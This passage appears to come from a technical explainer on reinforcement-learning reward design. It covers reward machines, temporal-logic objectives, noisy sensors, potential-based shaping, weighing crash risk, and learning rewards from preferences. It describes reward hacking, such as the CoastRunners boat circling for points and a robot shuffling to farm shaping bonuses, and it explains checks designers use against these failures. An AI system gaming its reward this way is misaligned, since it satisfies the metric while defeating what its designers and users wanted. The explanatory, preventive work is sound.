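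Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points and a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, the robot trained with CRM averaged nine laps in 1,000 steps. The same learning algorithm without CRM did no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation. Both versions received the machine state, so the difference came from reusing experience, not from having more memory.

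A hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each transition between machine states completed about six laps. Each policy learned to reach its own endpoint as fast as possible, so the robot ran past the endpoint before it could turn round. With CRM, the robot learned to slow down before turning.

The ranking of the two methods reversed on a second task, where the robot had to pass a series of points and received the large reward only at the last one. The hierarchical method reached the end in under 90 steps. CRM sometimes reached it in 120 steps but was unreliable. Reusing a step helps only if the step would have been useful in another machine state, and a robot that never gets near the last point has no such steps to reuse. Both methods also need more computation per step than ordinary learning.

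### Writing the task in temporal logic

Designers can also write the task as a logical formula. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers first used to specify how computer systems should behave, combines ordinary logic with operators for time. X means "at the next step", F means "eventually", G means "always" and U means "until". One formula for the coffee task is

G(request → F delivery)

This means that whenever there is a request, a delivery must happen then or later. A robot that delivers coffee every ten steps satisfies the formula, including all its unwanted deliveries. The designers need a second condition to prevent these:

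(¬delivery U request) ∨ G ¬delivery

Under this condition, no delivery may happen before the first request, or at all if no request comes. To cover the rest of the day, the condition must also hold from the step after each delivery.

A program can translate formulas like these into reward machines for tasks with a finite length, which saves people from drawing every transition. But Gómez Ruiz and colleagues warn that the translation typically produces large automata that hide the original meaning, so a team may find it easier to check a small handwritten reward machine than one generated from a formula.

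Standard LTL describes infinitely long runs, and the agent tries to maximize the probability that its run satisfies the formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked when an agent can learn to do this from a finite amount of experience. They used a standard criterion, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires the agent to find a policy within a chosen distance of the best one, with a chosen level of confidence, after a limited number of steps. They proved that an agent can meet this criterion in every environment only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the formula.

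Their counterexample is like a room with two buttons. Each press of one button has a small probability p of opening the way to the goal, and each press of the other has the same probability of opening a trap. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent must eventually reach the goal but does not know which button is which. If it keeps pressing the correct button, it will reach the goal with probability 1, however small p is.

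If p is one in a million, the agent has about a 1% chance of seeing either door open in 10,000 presses. Until it sees one open, it can only guess. More presses would help with this value of p, but for any fixed number of presses there is a smaller p that makes them almost useless.

Discounting removes the problem by making distant success worth little. If reaching the goal earned 1 and γ were 0.99, even the right button would be worth less than 0.0001, so the agent would lose almost nothing by guessing wrong. But it would then be solving a different task. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) notes that no general translation from LTL to discounted reward preserves the best policies, and offers a translation to average reward over an infinite run instead. This lets designers use existing algorithms, but Yang and colleagues point out that learning from average reward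 also has no such guarantee without further assumptions about the environment.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) shows that one extra parameter is enough to restore the guarantee. Yang and colleagues' result implies that no finite set of data can establish a safe value for this parameter in every environment, so a team needs another reason to trust the value it chooses.

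Many other methods translate the formula into rewards with adjustable settings, but these rewards are proxies for the formula. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-Learnable* (2023) points out that the best policy for the rewards becomes best for the formula only as the settings approach an unreachable limit.

The office robot's task can be finite. Its designers could require a delivery within ten minutes of each request during an eight-hour day and ignore requests made in the last ten minutes. At one step per second, 28,800 steps are always enough to determine whether the robot succeeded. This is a finite-horizon objective, so Yang and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply.

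### When the robot misreads an event

A correct reward machine still fails if it receives the wrong events. Even an accurate sensor can give many false alarms when an event is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives an example in which 2 of 108 grid cells contain coffee and a sensor is right 99% of the time in either kind of cell. A robot that visited every cell once would get, on average, 1.98 correct alarms and 1.06 false ones, so an alarm means only a 65% chance of coffee.

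*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to track the machine state when events are uncertain. The simplest treats the most likely interpretation as fact. In one test, a robot had to dig up gold and take it to a depot. It assigned a probability of 0.6 to a nearby cell containing gold, but the cell contained worthless pyrite. With this method, the robot often dug there once and went straight to the depot.

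The second method keeps a probability for each machine state but treats every reading as independent evidence. When the robot dug in a cell with a 0.3 chance of gold, its belief that it had gold rose to 0.3. Digging there again raised the belief to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, although a second dig did not make the cell more likely to contain gold. The robot learned to dig repeatedly in one place. In a kitchen task, an agent using this method often stayed in the entrance hall while its belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

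The third method trains a model to estimate the machine state from the whole history, so the model can learn that repeated readings come from the same source. The mining robot tried several cells when it used this method. In all four test environments, agents using the method performed about as well as an agent that received the true events. A memory-based agent that did not use the reward machine made little progress.

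The training rewards came from the true events, even though the finished policy did not need them. This matters in another test, where a car with only a forward-facing camera could not see the traffic light when reversing into a junction. The agent that treated likely readings as facts often reversed through the red light. It received a delayed penalty, but its estimate of the machine state did not show the risk.

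Outside the mining task, Li and colleagues trained the models for the third method on 2,000 episodes with correct labels. In practice, a team may struggle to collect enough examples of rare events. If the coffee robot almost never spills on someone, for instance, a model trained on ordinary deliveries may not recognise a spill.

### When the events or the rules are wrong

Better sensors don't help if the designers have left an event out of the reward machine. If someone asks for coffee aloud but the reward machine recognises only raised mugs, it stays in the "no order" state and the robot gets no reward for serving that person. If customers can cancel an order but there is no cancellation event, the reward machine will keep rewarding the robot for serving cups that nobody wants any more.

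*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) describes the difficulty of choosing events in advance. A labelling function has to be general enough for many tasks but specific enough for each one, so engineers must either keep extending it or try to anticipate everything. The paper's symbolic reward machines put conditions directly on the observed state. For example, a transition could happen when the robot's position satisfies x ≥ 4 and y ≤ 2, so engineers don't need to define an event called "in the kitchen". But the observation must still contain the relevant fact. If it includes only the robot's position, for instance, no condition on it can detect a spoken order.

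Some events also depend on how a measurement changes over time. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues define them with signal temporal logic, which applies to continuous measurements and time intervals. A designer could define "carried steadily" as keeping the cup's tilt below 10 degrees for five seconds. The logic also gives a margin. If the cup's greatest tilt was 7 degrees, the robot met the condition by 3 degrees. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short intervals for such events, because the margin of a formula that covers a whole episode is not very informative until the episode ends.

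A reward machine can also receive every event correctly and still encode the wrong task. The two-state version above has several such faults in an office with a dozen desks. The delivery event does not specify a desk, so the robot can complete an order from the far end of the office by leaving the cup at the nearest desk. If two people order, the first delivery closes both orders. The robot might also learn to take cups away early so that people order again.

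A separate reward machine for each desk fixes the first two faults. Fixing the third requires another event or penalty for taking away a cup that someone is still using. These faults may not reduce the reward during training, so the designers need to look for them beforehand.

Designers can check a reward machine by writing short sequences of events, agreeing on the correct reward for each, and running them through the machine. The sequences should include deliveries to the wrong desk, repeated orders and cancellations. If the machine is small, the designers can also inspect every transition. With two states and two events there are only eight cases, as in the table above.

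### Learning the reward machine from data

If the environment already gives rewards but nobody knows the rule behind them, an algorithm can try to infer a reward machine. Gaon and Brafman recorded sequences of states and actions and whether each sequence led to a reward. An automaton-learning algorithm then searched for a small machine that separated the rewarded sequences from the others. The agent added the machine's current state to its input, continued learning and revised the machine when new data contradicted it.

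The experiments compared two automaton-learning algorithms, L\* and EDSM. L\* selects particular sequences for the agent to try to reproduce. EDSM uses recorded sequences and merges states that appear equivalent. L\* did better on a task where the agent only had to choose actions in the right order, such as pulling one lever four times and then another. The agent could easily produce any sequence L\* selected. EDSM generally did better in a 5 × 5 grid where a robot had to clean stains before picking up fruit, because random movements made many of the sequences selected by L\* hard to reproduce.

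Learning required a lot of experience, with the grid experiments running for 25 million steps. The algorithms struggled when there were two history-dependent rewards to discover. Once an agent had found one, it tended to repeat the same behaviour and collected little evidence about the other.

In one experiment, Q-learning did slightly better with a machine learned by EDSM than with the correct one. The learned machine had partly encoded where objects were on that particular map. A team should therefore test a learned machine on new layouts before concluding that it captures the task's rule.

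Krug and Neider's learning algorithm starts with a single machine state. Whenever the predicted and actual rewards differ, it saves the episode as a counterexample and builds a new machine that agrees with all the saved episodes. This works if observations and rewards are reliable. If a sensor gives wrong readings, an algorithm that has to match every episode may add states just to fit the errors.

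*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents Prob-IRM, an algorithm that learns reward machines from uncertain recordings of events. Prob-IRM generates several possible event sequences from each recording and gives each sequence a weight. It can leave unlikely sequences unexplained if doing so produces a simpler machine. It starts learning a new machine when the current one too often gives the wrong probability that an episode succeeded or failed.

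In the tests, when a sensor with 80% confidence reported an event, the event had happened 80% of the time. At this confidence level, Prob-IRM learned to deliver coffee about as well as an agent with a handwritten reward machine. An older method that ignored sensor errors learned the task with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones. A recurrent agent without a reward machine never completed the task consistently.

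Prob-IRM did worse on longer tasks. With 80% confidence, it performed well when the agent had to visit up to three locations in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. If five reported events are each real with probability 0.8 and the errors are independent, all five are real only 33% of the time, so the algorithm gets few clean examples of a complete run. On the standard four-location task, inferring the machine also took 27% of the training time on average at this noise level, and up to 75% in the hardest cases.

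Prob-IRM uses the same independent updates that misled Li and colleagues' mining robot, so repeated readings from one place can still make it overconfident. It also assumes that the agent receives error-free signals of when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. In an office, someone would have to supply those signals.

All these methods infer the rule behind the rewards they receive. If the office task gives a reward of 1 for every cup, they will correctly infer that the reward doesn't depend on whether the cup was ordered, but they cannot infer that the designers wanted something else.

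### Generating it from language and images

A description in ordinary language is more direct evidence of what the designers want. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to turn task descriptions into events and reward machines, and a vision-language model to detect those events in images. The researchers tested 12 tasks in three simulated environments, with ten attempts to generate each reward machine.

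In 114 of the 120 attempts (95%), the generated machine gave the same results as an expert's on every sequence of events. The other six machines were malformed, which a program can usually detect. When the language model received the expert's list of events, all 120 attempts succeeded. This is strong evidence that current models can translate short, precise instructions. But the test instructions already specified the order of actions and what to avoid. An instruction such as "Bring people coffee" doesn't specify how to handle cancelled or simultaneous orders, so a correct translation may still not match what the designers want.

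Parac and colleagues trained their policies with the expert-written reward machines, so the success rates below reflect errors in reading images but not errors in generating the machines.

| Task | Best method without a reward machine | Reward machine, events from images | Reward machine, true events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a drawer and a window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
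| Close and lock both | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| Put a cube in a drawer | 6% | 87% | 86% |
| Collect three balls in order and avoid boxes | 18% | 56% | 58% |

*Success rates on five of the twelve tasks. All policies learned from recorded data.*

Using a reward machine helped on every task, including those where the alternatives had recurrent memory. The last two columns help locate the remaining errors. On the locking task, replacing the detected events with true ones raised success from 53% to 97%, so misread images caused most of the failures. The vision-language model had particular trouble recognising a closed drawer or window. On the ball-collecting task, true events raised success by only two percentage points, so most of the failures had another cause.

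Parac and colleagues reduced the effect of detection errors by tracking the probability of each machine state and using known physical constraints. For example, a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so a single report of an open drawer should not outweigh strong evidence that it is still locked. Compared with treating every detection as correct, this raised success from 59% to 98% on the task of opening the drawer and window, and from 16% to 53% on the locking task.

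Their method requires the rates at which the vision-language model misses each event and falsely reports it. They estimated these rates from correctly labeled recordings. The coffee robot's designers would need similar recordings from their own office of raised mugs, deliveries and cancellations, including some in poor light and some with people blocking the view.

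## Adding guidance and setting the weights

A reward machine can reward exactly the right events, but so rarely that an untrained robot never receives any reward. Designers then add reward terms to guide the robot through intermediate steps, and they have to set a weight for each term. Adding terms or setting their weights can change the task without anyone noticing.

### Guidance that replaced the task

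Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the program learned to ride in a loop. Each lap included a stretch towards the goal, so the program could collect the reward forever.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean racing well. Their trained boat instead circled a lagoon with three targets, timing its turns to hit each one as it reappeared. It averaged 20% more points than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way.

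DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as guidance that changed the best policy. The points came with the game and were not added by OpenAI's researchers. A team that adopts a ready-made score should therefore check it as carefully as a reward it designed itself.

The coffee robot can fall into the same trap. Suppose it is ten steps from a desk, delivering the cup earns 10 and ends the run, and γ = 0.99. To speed up learning, the designers add 1 for every step towards the desk and 0 for every step away. A robot that shuffles forwards and backwards forever collects 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is worth

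1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50

The delivery is worth only 10, or 9.1 after discounting. Even with the guidance collected on the way, the direct route totals 18.7.

A smaller bonus fixes the problem only if γ stays low enough. With a bonus of 0.1 per step, the loop is worth 5 and the robot delivers the coffee. But if the designers later raise γ to 0.999 so that the robot plans further ahead, the loop is worth 50 again. Subtracting 1 for every step away works much better, and cuts the value of the original loop to about 0.5.

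### Guidance that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this cancellation exact. The designers choose a potential Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it looks. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of H steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

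The potentials between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run continues forever and Φ is bounded, γᴴΦ(s_H) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

For the coffee robot, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the desk. The first step forwards then adds 1.09 to the reward, and stepping back subtracts 0.90.

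| Behaviour | Task reward only | With 1 per step towards the desk | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver directly | 9.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Shuffle back and forth forever | 0 | 50.3 | 10 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 10 |

*Discounted return from ten steps away.*

The potential adds exactly 10 to every row. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that shaping with a potential preserves the ranking of all behaviours that share the same distribution of starting states, including behaviours that depend on memory. The better of two imperfect policies therefore still scores higher.

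The guidance helps because it arrives early. Even the first step gets a higher reward if it leads towards the desk. In table-based Q-learning, adding F has the same effect as starting every estimate Q(s, a) higher by Φ(s). A bad potential therefore acts like a bad first guess, which can slow learning but cannot change the task.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that a bonus of any other form can change the best policy in some environment, so designers who use one need a reason to think it is safe.

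### Endings, hidden facts and changing potentials

Most training runs stop after a limited number of steps, which leaves the term γᴴΦ(s_H) in the sum. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the last state depends on the policy, so the agent can gain by choosing where to finish.

Suppose the designers make the potential 20 minus the distance to the desk and set it to zero on delivery. They forget to do the same for a stairwell one step from the desk, where a fall also ends the run, so the potential there is 19. From ten steps away, falling down the stairs is worth 7.4, while delivering the coffee is worth −0.9.

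The standard fix, explained in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to set Φ to zero in every state where a run can end. The fall is then worth −10, and the delivery is again 9.1 better. But *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that every run that misses the goal then has the same return, so whole-run totals don't show which failure came closest. Its method gives up the guarantee and keeps non-zero potentials at the end of a run to speed up learning.

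A time limit that exists only for convenience doesn't have to be treated as the end of a run. Q-learning can still include the estimated value of the next state in its update at the limit, and the extra term then does no harm. If the limit is part of the task, such as a ten-minute deadline for coffee, the potential has to be zero when time runs out.

Potentials may also depend on the past. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that take the history of visited states as input, since the same terms cancel. The coffee robot's potential should use the reward machine's state as well as the robot's position, because the robot should approach the coffee machine before it has a cup and the desk afterwards. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the idea to exploration bonuses, which can depend on everything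 an agent has encountered during training. It sets the potential to zero at the last step of each run, however long the run is.

A potential that depends on facts hidden from the robot is more dangerous. Suppose the robot chooses between two corridors on each trip, and they look identical to its camera. The left corridor gives no task reward and the right gives 0.5. In the simulator, the designers give the left corridor a potential of 1 and the right a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, going left adds an immediate bonus of 0.9. The matching deduction of 1 comes on the next trip, whichever corridor the robot picks then. Because the robot has no record of where it was, Q-learning spreads that deduction equally over both choices. Left therefore looks better than right, by 0.9 to 0.5, so the robot always goes left and gets no task reward.

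The guarantee about returns still holds in this example. Someone who added up the rewards over whole runs would find that always going right is better. The error occurs because Q-learning uses a single estimate for two different situations.

The designers can avoid it by defining the potential on the agent state, which is what the robot remembers. Each Q-value then shifts by exactly the potential of its agent state, so the guidance cancels out even if the memory is imperfect. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes belief-based potentials for the same purpose.

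Bahrpeyma also warns that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that never changes, whereas many current systems revise their guidance during training. If an algorithm stores and reuses old experiences, the stored rewards may come from an earlier potential and no longer cancel against the new ones. Storing only the task reward and recalculating the guidance at each reuse avoids mixing old and new rewards.

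### How many crashes is a trip worth?

A correct potential does not change the task reward, so the designers still have to specify that reward correctly. In most real tasks the reward combines several terms, and their weights determine which terms the agent will sacrifice for others.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications on learned driving. Thirteen clearly included guidance, such as penalties for changing lanes or for leaving the lane's centre. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the thirteen closely, and none of the eight separated the guidance from the task reward or discussed whether the guidance was safe.

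They then compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the trip that crashed a higher return, although one of these was for a racing game. The calculation ignores discounting, but discounting would not fix a reward function that steadily rewards driving, because it shrinks the later crash penalty more than the rewards collected before it.

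The other two rewards ranked a certain crash below parking, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. If p is the probability of a successful trip, the reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

One of the two comes from a 2018 system by Isele and colleagues for crossing intersections. The reward is −0.01 per 0.2-second step, −10 for a crash and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds and that a parked car stays still until the 20-second limit.

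| Trip | Time cost | Outcome | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Parked | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Crash halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

Solving for p gives 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, so driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked unless the car crashes on more than about one crossing in six.

The time limit affects this figure as much as the crash penalty does. For intersections with blocked views, the system used a limit of 60 seconds, which makes the total penalty for parking 3. With the other numbers unchanged, crossing would score at least as well as parking even if about one crossing in three ended in a crash. Engineers who lengthen an episode to give the car more time to learn could thus double the crash rate at which crossing still scores as well as parking.

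Designers can also choose an acceptable crash rate first and calculate the penalty from it. If they would accept one crash in 100,000 crossings, the crash penalty in this example should be about 180,000 instead of 10. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would count as acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 do.

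One objection to a huge penalty is that it teaches a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues accept the problem but reply that the acceptable level of risk does not depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting from a competent policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to the true value during training. In the second option, the smaller penalty is temporary guidance, and the final policy must still perform well under the full penalty.

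Their remaining checks cover loopholes, missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task. It is easy to count an outcome twice, for example by penalizing the car for both a collision and the resulting repair bill. Progress is also hard to score. If half the route earns half the reward, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

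Expressing every reward term in money can help designers set the weights, because some prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Designers can start from that figure when weighing a small risk of death against time and fuel, though they still have to decide whose costs to include.

### What happens when experts tune by hand

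People often adjust the weights until the trained agent's behavior looks right. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then watched 30 people with experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning do the same.

The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and its goal is to be fed for as many steps as possible. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added guidance.

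When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards made the correct policy optimal. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed and thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. These numbers rank the four states sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent would lose more reward on the long walk to the food and back than it would gain by eating.

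Most participants made the mistake behind this reward. In their spoken comments, 83% scored the states by how good each one seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

Booth and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 versions of the reward with different discount factors. The rankings of the rewards under γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). One reward yielded roughly 5,000 to 20,000 fed steps over training with γ = 0.99 and 87,000 to 102,000 with γ = 0.8. Which weights work well therefore depends partly on the algorithm and its settings, and a team that changes either may have to tune the weights again.

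Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 overfitted by the study's definition, meaning that a reward they had abandoned did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, since a reward can count as overfitted even if it suits the participant's own algorithm perfectly. It is more worrying that 16 of 30 rewards encoded the wrong task in some layout, because changing the algorithm can't fix that.

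### Comparing the reward with people's rankings

Training an agent for every set of weights is slow, and a team can catch some errors without it. The team asks people which of two runs they prefer, calculates the return of each under the proposed reward, and counts how often the two agree. Muslimani and colleagues turned this into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

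P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number that they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The score is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

In their example, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A fourth option succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, so its average return is 4. This gamble has a higher return than parking, but a person would probably rank it below parking. The two rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

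Without the gamble, the three remaining pairs all agree, so the score is a perfect 1. A team that compares only single runs can therefore miss the fault that the indifference calculation reveals. The score also gives every pair the same weight, so accepting a 10% chance of a crash lowers it by the same amount as reversing two nearly identical drives. People should look at the individual disagreements as well as the total.

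Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for the same food-and-water task. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and the ranked runs, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. The researchers generated the ranking from the true task measure, so the result shows how useful the score is when human rankings are reliable.

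*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task, in which eleven practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander while consulting an expert's choices between 15 pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score and 20% if not. Only six people saw the score and five did not, and the reported spread implies that one of those five people's agents landed almost every time while the other four's almost always failed. The difference is promising but could easily be much smaller or larger with more people. Tuning was still laborious, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without.

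Guidance can distort comparisons between runs. Potential-based terms don't change the ranking of endless runs that start in the same way, but short clips stop at different potentials, which can change their ranking. It is safer to calculate the score from the task reward alone.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can do much of the tuning. In Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model writes several reward functions as code, reinforcement learning trains a policy with each, and the model uses the results to write the next batch. Because this process automates trial and error, it risks the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found, unless the team also tests the final reward function with other algorithms and layouts. The process also requires a great deal of training.

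*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards written by language models for tasks where success is rare. The generated code did not have to be potential-based and could include terms such as penalties for making no progress, so it was not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which runs score best, but the agent cannot collect it repeatedly. A bonus at every step is riskier because it can reward delay. Suppose the generated reward gives the coffee robot 0.2 for each step it holds a full cup. With γ = 0.99, holding the cup forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, while delivering it is worth 10.

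Parac and colleagues had more success when they asked a language model for reward machines, which have a fixed structure that a program can check. A fixed structure could also make model-written guidance safer. The model can write only the potential Φ, while fixed code calculates γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and sets Φ to zero at every ending. If Φ uses only what the agent remembers, a mistake in Φ may waste training time, but it will not make the robot hoard coffee. If the model also writes the task reward, that reward still needs the same checks as one written by a person.

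### An order for the checks

Most of these checks need only a calculator and a few conversations, so they can come before any training:

1. Write the task reward without guidance, along with the discount factor, the step length and every way a run can end.
2. For each positive term, calculate what the agent would earn by collecting it forever. A reward of c every k steps is worth c/(1 − γᵏ). If that exceeds the value of finishing, change the term.
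3. Ask the people who know the task to rank about a dozen varied runs, including a failure, a run in which the agent does nothing and a gamble between success and failure. Look at every pair that the reward reverses.
4. For each serious harm, calculate the rate at which the reward is indifferent between acting and doing nothing. Ask those same people whether they would accept that rate, and repeat the calculation whenever the time limit changes.
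5. Try to learn from the task reward alone. If that fails, add guidance as a potential based on the agent state, with a value of zero at every real ending.
6. Train with at least two algorithms or discount factors and in the hardest layout available. Record the task return separately from the guidance.
7. If the agent learns too slowly, change the potential or the algorithm. Change the task reward only when the results show that it misstates what people want.

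## Learning the reward from people

Some goals are easier to recognise than to define. The coffee robot's designers can count requested deliveries, but they may be unable to write a formula for driving considerately past people who are talking. Anyone who watches two videos of the robot can still usually say in which one it drives more considerately, and preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward to such judgments.

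Learning the reward from people is worthwhile when they can reliably recognise good behaviour but no program can count the events that make it good. If a program can count them, a written reward takes less work and is easier to check. For example, in *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) wanted a simulated hopping robot to do two backflips in each jump. They found it hard to design a suitable reward by hand, so they trained the robot with 300 human comparisons instead.

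### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method has four steps:

1. Show a person two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better.
2. Have a neural network give every step a score, and add up the scores in each clip.
3. Adjust the network so that the clip with the higher total is more likely to be the one the person chose.
4. Train a policy on the learned scores with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

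The third step needs a rule that turns totals into probabilities. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If clips A and B have totals G_A and G_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(G_A) / [exp(G_A) + exp(G_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(G_A − G_B))]

Equal totals give each clip a 50% probability of being chosen. A difference of 2 gives the clip with the higher total 88%, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. The network's penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's choice. If it assigned 88% to clip A, the penalty is 0.13 when the person chose A and 2.13 when the person chose B.

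Occasional disagreement between raters helps because it shows how much the totals differ. If 88% choose A, the difference is 2. If everyone chooses A, we can tell from the formula only that the difference is large. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that with unlimited comparisons, the choice probabilities determine every return up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. The proof assumes that raters see everything and choose as the formula predicts.

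The formula usually comes with the further assumption that a judgment is a sum of scores for separate steps. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, still computes a clip's return by adding a score for each state.

### When order and context matter

The coffee task breaks this assumption when the state does not record orders. In that case, a clip in which someone raises a mug before the robot brings coffee gets the same total reward as one in which they raise it afterwards. The model therefore predicts that raters will split evenly between the two clips, although nearly everyone would prefer the first.

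Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let the score for each step depend on a hidden state h as well:

G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

A recurrent network learns both the scoring rule R and the update rule δ from whole runs, each labelled with its total return. It therefore has to infer which steps produced the reward and what information to store.

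They tested this on five simulated tasks and compared it with a model that scores each step separately.

| Task | What the reward depends on | Error without memory | Error with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Whether 50 steps have passed | 130.8 | 0.61 |
| Moving | Where a moving treasure zone is now | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | Whether the agent has collected a key | 7.8 | 0.39 |
| Charger | How long the agent has charged | 7.8 | 0.13 |
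| Lunar Lander | How long the craft has been on the pad | 2.3 | 0.50 |

*Mean squared error in predicted returns. Errors are not comparable between tasks.*

Predicting the total well does not guarantee useful rewards for individual steps. Another recurrent design predicted only the total, then derived step rewards by subtraction. It had the lowest error on the Lunar Lander returns, but its step rewards were poor, and agents trained on them almost never learned to hover after taking off again. Agents trained with the model in the table did learn to hover. These agents also received the model's hidden state as an input, which matters because agents given the true reward without the hidden state performed poorly.

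A program generated all the labels, and Early and colleagues knew in advance that two numbers were enough to represent the hidden state. The results therefore show that a network can recover this kind of rule from clean data, but not that people's judgments follow one.

Kim and colleagues used real judgments, though they made them themselves. Their model uses a transformer to score a clip as a weighted sum of rewards, Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ. The reward r̂ₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip, so one striking moment can dominate the score. They collected 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task and trained policies from recorded data.

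| Tasks (four of each) | Benchmark's own reward | Separate step scores | Recurrent model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

*Average scores. The first two rows are relative to an expert's score of 100, and the last gives success rates in per cent.*

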